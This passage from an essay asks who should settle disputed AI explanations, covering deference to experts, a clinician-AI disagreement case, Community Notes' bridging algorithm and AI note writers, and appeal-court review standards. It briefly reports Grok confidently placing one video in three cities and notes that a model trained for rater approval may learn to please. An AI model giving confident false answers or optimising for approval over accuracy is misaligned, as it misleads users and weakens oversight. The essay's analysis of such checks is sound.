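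Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* points out that researchers can also agree because they share a bias or an enemy. For Miller, a consensus is likely to reflect knowledge when knowledge best explains the agreement. The consensus on thimerosal does well by this standard, because large studies looked for harm and didn't find it. Public doubt does little to weaken that consensus. Cardiff University's *What type of deference to science do we owe each other?* argues that it can be reasonable to accept scientific testimony that many laypeople dispute.

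A more basic objection is that experts may not judge much better than anyone else. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. This is a serious problem for experts who guess at how a war will end, but it matters less for a toxicologist who reports what several large studies measured.

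### Anderson's checklist

Goldman is guarded about how well novices can do. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic and argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily assess the testimony on global warming. The reader should look at four things:

- **Expertise.** Active researchers in the field rank above scientists from other fields, and leaders whose work other experts build on rank highest.
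- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, fabricated data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
- **Epistemic responsibility.** Responsible experts submit to peer review, share their data and answer objections.
- **Consensus.** Reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and statements from scientific academies show whether trustworthy experts agree.

Anderson's example of irresponsibility is someone who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A reader can see without knowing any biology that this isn't an answer. If the denier had said that two of the animals were reptiles, that would have been false, but it would at least have had the form of an answer.

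Chatbots are very good at writing things that look like answers. In the Minab exchange, Grok's claim about a matching silver car looked like one, and only someone who had watched both videos would have known it was false.

The checklist also takes more work than Anderson suggests. A person with a high-school education may not know which journals matter in toxicology or how to tell a good survey of experts from a biased one. A model could help by finding and linking to the reviews and the academies' statements. This fits the expert view because readers can still check the experts' own words.

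### When experts disagree or are wrong

When experts are divided, Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on a non-rational basis. Anderson also recommends suspending judgement until a consensus forms. A model that followed this advice would describe the disagreement and give no verdict. It shouldn't simply favour the larger group, since a smaller group can provide stronger evidence if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. It also can't always rely on fact-checkers, because they sometimes disagree.

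Deferring to experts is harder to defend when the consensus is mistaken. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two researchers in Australia, linked many ulcers to a bacterium, but the profession took years to accept their finding. A model that reported expert opinion in 1985 would have misled patients about the cause, and a reader who followed Anderson's advice to side with a consensus against a handful of dissenters would also have been wrong.

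It doesn't follow that the model should have overruled the doctors. To do better than the consensus, it would have needed to distinguish Marshall and Warren from the many dissenters who were wrong, and to be right more often than not when it sided with a dissenter. Even without that ability, it could have helped by telling patients that two researchers disputed the usual account and explaining their evidence.

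Hardwig grants that even the best experts may be mistaken. His rule lets outsiders propose criticisms, so a model that finds an error in the research can put it to the experts. But the people who judge the criticism may be the ones who made the error, and if they have the final say, nobody else can overturn their answer.

### When a doctor and an AI disagree

Medicine already faces disagreements between experts and models. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old who arrives at hospital short of breath. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. Untreated lung clots can kill, but very small ones may not need treatment, and this patient has a history of internal bleeding, so blood thinners could cause further bleeding. An AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians,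 recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

Pozzi and colleagues reject three general rules for such cases:

- **Defer to the AI.** Some philosophers favour this because the system may be more accurate, or because it has learned from many experts. But PE-TER compares the patient's data with those of similar patients, while Parker can see that the patient is stable and hear about bad experiences with blood thinners.
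- **Let the human overrule it.** The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to do this, but the power to overrule doesn't tell Parker when to use it. It can also do harm. At the British theme park Alton Towers, staff overruled a computerised safety system on a rollercoaster, and five people were seriously hurt.
- **Ask a second doctor.** This takes time that the patient may not have, and the second doctor may suggest a third treatment.

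A rule that calls for a second opinion only when doctor and AI disagree also misses cases where both are wrong and their agreement makes the doctor more confident. Another group of researchers calls this false confirmation.

Pozzi and colleagues would rather treat the disagreement as information. Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which Pozzi and colleagues describe as neither deferring to PE-TER nor overruling it. They advise against any standard protocol for disagreements because the causes vary too much.

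They are right that Parker should take PE-TER seriously, but somebody still has to choose the treatment. In their example Parker chooses, and could have rejected the recommendation entirely. Parker therefore has the final say over what the hospital offers, though the patient can refuse it. A compromise isn't automatically safer either. If the clot needs full treatment, a short course may be too little, and if it needs none, the patient risks bleeding for nothing.

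Parker can examine the patient, explain the choice and answer for it afterwards. Those are good reasons to let Parker decide, even if PE-TER is more likely to be right about the clot.

### Who counts as an expert

The arguments so far depend on readers and models being able to tell who the experts are. Hardwig advises asking other experts, which works only for someone who already trusts a few of them. The user who asked Grok whether the CDC is a reliable source had lost that trust. According to Holst and Molander, one of Estlund's objections to rule by experts rests on the same difficulty, that people will unavoidably disagree about who the experts are.

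One answer is to leave the choice to the profession, which trains and certifies its own members. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik think this is not enough in fields that affect the public, where expert authority also depends on whether the public regards someone as an expert. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson doubts that such fields need different standards for training and credentials, and asks whether a layperson should sit on a virologist's dissertation committee but not an astrobiologist's. That worry is fair when it comes to examining virologists, but certifying that someone understands viruses doesn't settle whether schools should close, which also depends on what parents and teachers value.

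Another approach defines experts by what they do for others. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes one such account, in which an expert is someone who can help laypeople cognitively. If "someone" can include software, a good enough model would itself be an expert, and leaving the final say with experts would not exclude it.

Even a model that only reports expert opinion has to choose whose opinions to include. On thimerosal, it must decide whether to cite a retired chemist with a popular newsletter alongside the CDC. Some readers will suspect censorship if it leaves the chemist out, but giving both equal space will lead others to think toxicologists are divided. The model should at least state whose views it included and why, so that readers can object to the selection.

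## The case for leaving the final say with crowds

A crowd can rule on a contested claim even if its members can't agree on who the experts are. Community Notes, the correction system on X, is the largest attempt to do this, and its volunteer raters have a wide range of politics. Supporters hope that many fallible judgements will combine into a reliable one, and that readers will be more willing to accept a correction that people on their own side helped to approve. An AI model can write the explanation, but the crowd decides whether it appears.

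### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

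C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every k large enough to be a majority.

With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

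Larger crowds do better only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 25% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that chance further. A simple vote is therefore a bad way to settle a claim on which experts agree but most of the public is mistaken. It also can't settle questions of values, since Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that there is a right answer.

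Copying can remove the benefit too. If all eleven voters copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. Even if only five copy the source and the other six decide alone, most of the benefit is lost. When the source is wrong, all six must be right to outvote the five, which happens less than 5% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 62% of the time, barely better than a single voter.

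Raters on Community Notes are not fully independent. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a rater's standing rises when their rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, which gives them a reason to guess how others will rate the note. Some raters may also be following instructions. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note rebutting a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. Raters approved the note within about three hours. A Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, which has more than 160,000 subscribers, then asked them to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused this, but researchers found at least 20 other cases of this channel or another urging subscribers to rate notes.

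Political loyalty is a more ordinary cause of shared errors. If most raters lean the same way, they can make the same mistakes, like the five voters with one source, and a majority vote would display whatever their side likes.

### How the bridging algorithm works

Community Notes tries to solve this problem with a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. The basic version works as follows:

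1. Raters mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the algorithm records this as 1, 0.5 or 0.
2. For every rater and note, the algorithm calculates: predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).
3. It adjusts all of these numbers until the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for extreme values.
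4. X displays the note if its helpfulness score is high enough.

The leniency term adjusts for raters who mark nearly everything helpful. The algorithm infers viewpoints from the ratings alone, without any data on raters' politics, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar scores. In practice, negative scores correspond to left-leaning raters and positive scores to right-leaning ones.

A simplified example shows why the last term matters. Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, nobody is especially lenient or harsh, and every rater's viewpoint is either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Only left-leaning raters like Note A, while both groups like Note B.

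| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the left | 1 | 1 |
| Rating from the right | 0 | 1 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0 | 0.5 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula predicts a rating of 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from raters on the left and 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from raters on the right. Viewpoint accounts for all of the difference, so the note's helpfulness score is 0. The score would still be 0 if 90 of 100 raters leaned left, even though Note A would then have 90% approval and easily win a majority vote.

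If only left-leaning raters see a note and they all like it, the note's being helpful would explain their ratings as well as its merely being left-wing. The penalty for extreme values is five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so the best fit attributes the ratings mostly to viewpoint. In the simplified example, the note gets a helpfulness score of only about 0.08 and a viewpoint score of about −0.42.

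*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) puts the basic threshold for display at a helpfulness score of 0.4 and classes notes below −0.05 as "Not Helpful". *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) adds that a note's viewpoint score must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) list other parts of the current system: extra models for particular topics and groups of raters, minimum numbers of helpful ratings, and filters that remove unreliable raters. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings before it can appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's engineers. Even so, the helpfulness score largely determines which notes appear. When Andreou and Sirivianos recalculated it from public data, it separated the notes X had displayed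 from those it had rejected almost perfectly.

Bridging loosely resembles Estlund's requirement that power be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and it has some of the same appeal. But Estlund's requirement applies to the justification for a whole procedure, which a person can accept even if some decisions go against them. The bridging algorithm requires agreement on each note, and it does not assess whose viewpoint is reasonable.

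### Where bridging fails

Agreement is hardest to find on contested claims. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes together with data on political divisions in 13 countries. They attribute the shortage of notes on polarising posts to the system's design. Under that design, an accurate correction stays hidden if one side won't accept it.

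A single political scale also leaves out other kinds of disagreement. Two people can vote the same way and differ over whether to believe public health agencies or official statistics. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave every rater and note a second viewpoint score, which they interpret as trust in institutions. The second score improved predictions of ratings left out of the fit, while a third added little.

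They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had displayed 71.5% of those that were also near the middle of the trust scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle. A note about thimerosal could fall into the second group if people in both parties who trust the CDC liked it and those who don't trust the CDC didn't. The existing algorithm would record the note as having little appeal, without recording that one group strongly supported it. Adding the trust scale wouldn't by itself get such notes displayed, because their helpfulness scores are low with or without it, and some may be worse notes. But it would show X what people are disagreeing about.

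The algorithm also depends on the quality of its raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the algorithm, after adjusting for leniency and viewpoint, gives every rater's remaining judgement equal weight, including raters who pay no attention to quality. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* describes simulations in which a minority deliberately marks down helpful notes. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes in these simulations, and small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. The raters were simulated, but the Telegram appeals suggest that some real raters would be willing to try such manipulation.

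### AI writers and human raters

Writing a sourced correction takes effort, and volunteers can't cover everything. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI writers to Community Notes. These writers propose notes, which X labels as AI-generated, and humans rate them under the same rules as human-written notes. Miller and colleagues call it a founding principle that users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes appear.

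An AI writer must first pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes. For example, at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. Its daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all the notes counted. A writer can submit 50 notes a day with a hit rate of 10%, and 500 with a hit rate of 20%. If raters reject eight of its last ten notes that received a verdict, the limit drops to two a day.

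The quotas protect raters' time, which is the system's scarcest resource. They also give AI writers a reason to avoid the most divisive subjects. A careful note on election fraud lowers a writer's hit rate if only one side likes it, while a note on an obviously fake shark photo probably raises it.

Raters seem to like AI notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. The AI notes were probably at a disadvantage, because the AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, the human note usually came first. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI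 notes only 22, and the algorithm tends to give lower scores to notes with fewer ratings.

Individual ratings show a different pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and left-leaning raters favored them by a similar margin. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker recalculated the notes' helpfulness using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes again scored higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for human notes. The AI notes' advantage was largest on subjects such as health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, like the fake picture of the Minab burials.

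*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, covers all the notes written from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes but 8.9% of the human notes. Among notes that got a clear verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes.

This comparison is less fair to humans than it looks. Purnell reports that 17.6% of human notes said the post was *not* misleading, so X's rules barred them from display. Excluding those notes raises the human display rate to about 10.9%. AI writers also work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, whereas humans write about any post they choose, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. Still, some of the remaining gap probably reflects better AI notes, given Li and Bakker's results on identical posts.

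When raters marked a note unhelpful, they were less likely to call it biased or speculative if an AI had written it, but more likely to say that the post hadn't needed a note (50.6% of unhelpful ratings for AI notes, against 42.4% for human notes). AI writers seem to be good at explaining but worse at judging whether an explanation is needed.

None of these figures measures accuracy directly. Raters say whether a note is helpful, so a persuasive note with a subtle mistake could be rated very helpful. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, but the study dates from 2024, before AI accounts could write notes.

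In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which lets raters help with the writing. Grok writes a draft, raters suggest changes, and the system decides which suggestions to use in the next version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions written by early May. Revision generally made the notes more helpful, especially when a rater had challenged the draft's main claim. The system was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. Yet these notes reached the public less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people took part. They may still have been useful, because they mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes.

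### Posts that never get a note

AI writers have increased the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86.0% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer joined. But most posts that people doubt still get no note.

Wack and Warren's main sample contains 29,294 posts that people asked Grok to check in January or February 2026. Of these, 84.4% had no note of any kind and only 3.3% had one on display. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds, while displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Bobek and colleagues found a similar pattern in spring 2025. Grok usually answered first, and the two systems covered few of the same posts. Note coverage may have improved since then, because AI writers now produce far more notes and X uses questions to Grok to help choose posts for them to annotate.

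A quick answer is useful only if it is right, and a displayed note reaches everyone who sees the post, while a Grok reply may reach only the person who asked. But for most doubted posts the crowd never delivers an answer, so the realistic choice is between Grok's answer and none.

Elections are a particularly bad case. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* describes research by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard collected posts making false claims about the November 2026 US midterms, such as that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show ID. It concluded that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims, and only 13 of the posts carried a note. X's owner, Elon Musk, who has said that the system can correct him too, had promoted at least four of the claims, and none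 of those posts had a note. NewsGuard decided which claims were false, so someone who distrusts it might dispute the exact figure, but there is little room for dispute about the ID claim.

More raters would help with some of this. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of being displayed. The shortage is worse in small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos report that X displayed 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% worldwide, but that the Greek rate would be 11.68% if Greek notes got as many ratings as others. The other 46% of the notes without a verdict had at least ten ratings. Raters probably disagree about many of those, and more ratings from the same sorts of people won't change that.

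X's rules also prevent the crowd from publicly confirming that a post is accurate. Until March 2022, notes saying that a post was not misleading could receive a status like any other note. X paused this because raters often said that such posts didn't need a note. It later began giving these notes statuses again, but they still can't receive "Helpful", the status that leads to display. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok's plain verdicts were split almost evenly between true and false, so the crowd can't publicly answer about half of these doubts. Adding AI writers doesn't help, since according to Purnell they can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading.

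Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing note means that the crowd thought a post was fine, couldn't agree about it, or never looked at it. They may well assume the first. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the ones without warnings.

### Who decides when AI writes the notes

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all the notes that users could see, according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. Much of the power this gave them was going to X, although Indicator thought at the time that it was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, after Miller and colleagues published their paper, DiResta and Indicator's staff reported in *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026) that X itself ran six of the accounts. In September, those six wrote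 more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes rated helpful.

X calls the software behind these accounts the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues stress that it gets no special treatment, because it uses the same public interface as other AI writers, has to earn its quota, and faces the same raters. DiResta replies that it still has advantages, because X can run Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders pay for both. The Community Writer produces far more notes than other writers, but they don't seem to be exceptionally good. Raters approve about 9% of them if deleted notes are included, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific humans.

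Raters still have the final say on whether a particular note appears. They can reject anything the Community Writer proposes, and they do so constantly. The published rules give X's staff no vote to save a rejected note. X has also published the algorithm and the ratings, which is why outsiders could produce most of the findings above.

But software makes most of the decisions about which explanations raters get to judge. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts. Its own filters discarded all but about 40,000, and raters approved around 3,600 of those. The software also withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers a lot of time, and no one could expect them to read all 240,000 drafts.

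Some of those decisions exclude posts that would benefit from a note. The Community Writer's first filter removed 83% of the posts on the largest list before any drafting began. The removed posts included about a quarter of those on the list for which human volunteers wrote notes that X later displayed. Those posts still got notes because humans were also writing them.

The raters influence the drafts indirectly. Two versions of Grok write the drafts, and X trained one of them on notes people had found helpful. Other models predict whether raters will approve a draft, and users' requests help determine which posts the software considers. Miller and colleagues see this as guidance from the community, and in a way it is. But a model trained to win approval learns what raters like, which teaches it to be accurate only if raters notice when a note is wrong.

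Raters may not catch an error in a note, especially if they check it with Grok. Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning rater both doubt a note that Grok drafted, ask Grok about it, and get the same mistaken answer. They approve the note, and the algorithm treats their agreement as strong evidence because they usually disagree. Bridging protects against errors that follow political lines, but it can't detect an error that both sides got from the same model. It isn't clear how many raters check notes with Grok, but X could ask them. It could also reduce the risk by encouraging raters to open a note's sources before they vote.

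Human writers are another safeguard, because they can propose a better note when they think the AI's is wrong. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 30% had no AI proposal and 42% had no human one. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. Some probably were, but others may never have seen the post, or may have decided not to compete with software that usually proposes a note first. Purnell found no drop in human note-writing up to March 2026. If volunteers did stop writing notes, raters could still reject X's explanation of a contested claim, but they would often have no alternative.

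## Appellate review as a pattern for checking a model's explanations

Courts are a natural pattern for checking an AI model's explanations because judges, like the people who check explanations, often have to decide without being sure who is right. A judge must also end the dispute and give reasons for the decision, unlike volunteers on Community Notes, who can reject an explanation by ticking a few boxes and never have to defend their choice. Appeal courts are the closest match because they check work that somebody else has already done.

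### Final without being infallible

Having the final say doesn't make a court right. Justice Robert Jackson made this point in *Brown v. Allen*, a 1953 US Supreme Court case involving prisoners who had lost in state courts and wanted federal judges to review their convictions. He observed that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some decisions, which reflects a difference in outlook between judges and doesn't prove that the higher court did better justice. He wrote of the justices that "we are infallible only because we are final", and said that a "super-Supreme Court" would in turn reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

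The same goes for any reviewer who can overrule a model. If a platform lets a panel of toxicologists overrule a chatbot, the panel's rulings will be final, but the platform still needs evidence that the panel is usually right when it disagrees with the chatbot.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a game to explain how a ruling can be final and still wrong. Players who keep score themselves may disagree, so they appoint a scorer whose rulings settle the matter. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer is supposed to apply it. If a football referee misses a goal, the result stands, but spectators who say the ball crossed the line are correct. Hart contrasted this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer can't make a mistake.

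Hart disagreed with sceptics who think that, because the law seems to be whatever the highest court says it is, it works like scorer's discretion. But he accepted that judges have some discretion, as *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* describes a 1956 essay in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the plain application of a rule. A judge who exercises discretion still has to reason, within limits.

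The school in the video was in Minab regardless of Grok's reply. A reader who thinks Grok's answer settles where the video was filmed is treating the question like a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

### How closely an appeal court looks

An appeal is not usually a second trial. The court works from a record of the testimony, documents and rulings in the original case, along with any written reasons the judge gave. The losing side has to point to a mistake, and the kind of mistake determines the standard of review, meaning how far the higher court defers to the lower one:

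- On questions of law, the appeal court looks afresh, which lawyers call *de novo* review. If it thinks the trial judge misread a statute, it substitutes its own reading.
- Findings of fact stand unless they are clearly wrong.
- Judgement calls, such as whether to allow a late witness, stand unless the judge abused their discretion, for example by making a choice that no reasonable judge would make.

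Jackson explains that appeal courts defer more to trial judges on facts than on law because the trial judge watches the witnesses, hears both sides and spends far more time on the case than an appeal court can. The appeal court has only a printed transcript.

Deference also makes reviewers less likely to overturn correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer who judges every answer afresh corrects 6 of the 10 errors but wrongly reverses 9 of the 90 right answers, so the score falls to 87. A more cautious reviewer who reverses only clear errors might correct 4 and wrongly reverse 1 right answer, which raises the score to 93.

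With a weaker model, fresh review would now do better than the cautious approach. If the model had got only 60 answers right, and both reviewers corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates as before, fresh review would raise the score to 78 and the cautious approach only to about 75. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the right standard depends on how good the model is, so one that suits this year's model may be too intrusive for a better one.

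### When a source has to earn deference

US judges have also had to decide how far to trust specialists outside the courts. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they had spent on call in case of fire. The official who administered the wage law had published views on when waiting counts as work. Legal Planet's *After Loper, It's Skidmore All the Way* (2024) quotes the Supreme Court's answer that such views don't bind judges but can have "power to persuade". How much weight they deserve depends on how thorough the official's work was, how good the reasoning is, and how consistent it is with what the official said before and afterwards.

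A stronger rule, known as Chevron after the case that created it, later required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), where fishing businesses had objected to costs that a federal fisheries agency imposed on them. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute allows and can't defer to an agency merely because the statute is ambiguous. Jacobi and Mickel note that this turned Skidmore from a backup into the main way for an agency's reading to influence a court.

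The change from Chevron to Skidmore resembles a move from preemption to the total evidence view. Under Chevron, a judge had to accept an agency's reasonable reading even if they preferred another. Now the judge weighs the agency's reading along with other reasons, and gives it more weight if it is well argued.

Some judges doubt that Skidmore involves deference. The Heritage Foundation's *After Chevron, a New Birth of Deference for the Administrative State?* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh as saying during the Loper Bright arguments that "deference" wasn't the right term. He is right if a judge works through the agency's argument and finds it convincing. But thoroughness and consistency are signs that a source is reliable, and a judge who gives weight to them is deferring a little.

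Grok's answers about Minab would have done badly under Skidmore, which considers consistency, because they placed the same video in three cities within a day. But a user who saw only one reply couldn't have known that, so testing for consistency requires a record of what the model told other users.

Loper Bright gave judges the final say on what statutes mean because interpreting law is their job, even though they don't know more than the agency about fishing. Courts can still defer to agencies on facts. A similar division might work for a model's explanation, which usually mixes questions the model can answer well with questions it shouldn't decide.

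### One explanation, four kinds of review

Suppose the manager of a clinic asks a chatbot whether to stop using a flu vaccine that contains thimerosal. The chatbot advises against stopping and gives four reasons. A platform could send each to a different reviewer:

| Part of the explanation | Reviewer | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation: the CDC calls side effects "usually mild" | Software, or anyone with the CDC page open | Fresh review |
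| Factual finding: several large studies found no harm at vaccine doses | A fact-checker with the same studies | Clear error |
| Weighing of evidence: those studies count for more than research on thimerosal combined with another mercury compound | A toxicologist | Skidmore: weight according to the reasons given |
| Value judgement: keeping up the supply of vaccine matters more than reassuring worried parents | The clinic | No deference |

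This mapping is an illustration. It doesn't describe an existing system, and someone else could reasonably choose other reviewers or standards.

The quotation gets no deference because the reviewer can see everything the chatbot saw. Checking it is also cheap.

Clear error is a sensible standard for the factual finding only if the chatbot was better placed than the fact-checker, as a trial judge is better placed than an appeal court. The chatbot may have been better placed if it read 200 studies and the fact-checker has one afternoon. If it read three abstracts, the fact-checker can read them too and has no reason to defer.

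A toxicologist might weigh the studies differently and still accept the chatbot's weighing as one a careful specialist could defend. Where toxicologists disagree, two chatbots could reach opposite conclusions and both pass review. A reviewer who picked one conclusion would be hiding the disagreement, though some people will find it unsatisfying to let both pass. The clinic makes the value judgement because it decides which vaccines to stock, although parents can still refuse them.

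People can disagree about whether a sentence states a fact or a value judgement. "The vaccine is safe" combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement that the risk is low enough, though it sounds like a factual finding. Lawyers have the same trouble with questions that mix law and fact. Whoever sorts the sentences therefore has some power over the result, and could protect a weak value judgement from scrutiny by labelling it a fact.

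An explanation can also pass all four checks and still mislead by leaving out an important study. Someone has to look for omissions, which in court is usually the opposing side's job.

### Bodies that already hear appeals

Several bodies already review disputed decisions on large websites. The best known is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on each post. It can decline the Board's wider recommendations but must respond to them publicly.

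The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The Board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. The report gives no reversal rate, and such a rate would be hard to interpret. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were "summary" decisions, which the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines as cases where Meta reversed its original decision after the Board had selected them. Counting those as reversals would make Meta look worse than a random sample of its decisions would.

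The Board's influence on Meta's rules is also hard to measure. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's five-year review, credits Meta with implementing 75% of more than 300 recommendations. But according to the annual report, published information showed that Meta had fully carried out 60 of 317 recommendations and partly carried out 47, about a third in total. Most of the others that the Board counted as implemented were still in progress or were changes that Meta reported without publishing proof.

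In the EU, Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets people take disputes with platforms to certified independent bodies. Their decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Of these, 12,400 were eligible, and decisions took 65 days on average. In the 2,907 cases where it saw the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Another body, User Rights, analyzes 8,749 proceedings in *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*.

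People tend to bring cases they think they can win, so the 59% doesn't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong. More than 1,000 of the cases came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or monitor it. Appeals Centre Europe overturned only 96 of 310 decisions (31%) in which platforms had left misinformation up. It checks whether a platform followed its own policies, and those policies may allow many false claims.

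Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a group of volunteers elected by other editors, goes further in avoiding questions of truth. It rules on editors' conduct and leaves the content of articles to them. It can ban someone who keeps misrepresenting sources, but it won't decide whether an article's claim is correct. It now takes only a handful of full cases a year, and since it usually hears them first-hand, it has no comparable reversal rate.

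| Body | What it rules on | Reversals | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Whether Meta followed its policies, values and human rights commitments | No rate in its annual report | Yes, on individual posts |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Whether a platform followed its own policies | 59% where it saw the content | No |
| Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee | How editors behave | Not comparable | Yes, on editors |

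These bodies offer little guidance for a tribunal that would decide whether a disputed claim is true, because none of them exists to do that. They are more useful as models for a tribunal that checks how a chatbot handled its sources, since misquoting a study is wrong even if the conclusion is right.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A court normally hears from two sides, and the loser has both a motive to find mistakes and enough knowledge of the case to spot them. A person who asks a chatbot a question has no opponent. If the answer is wrong but agreeable, nobody complains, and the people it harms may never see it. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes a court inside each AI company to interpret the company's published rules for its model. Its judges would investigate for themselves, as judges in some small claims courts do. This helps once a case arrives, but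 somebody still has to notice the error. The proposal relies on users to flag replies and on the model to flag cases where it is unsure how its rules apply. The model could miss errors like Grok's about Peshawar, where it didn't sound unsure.

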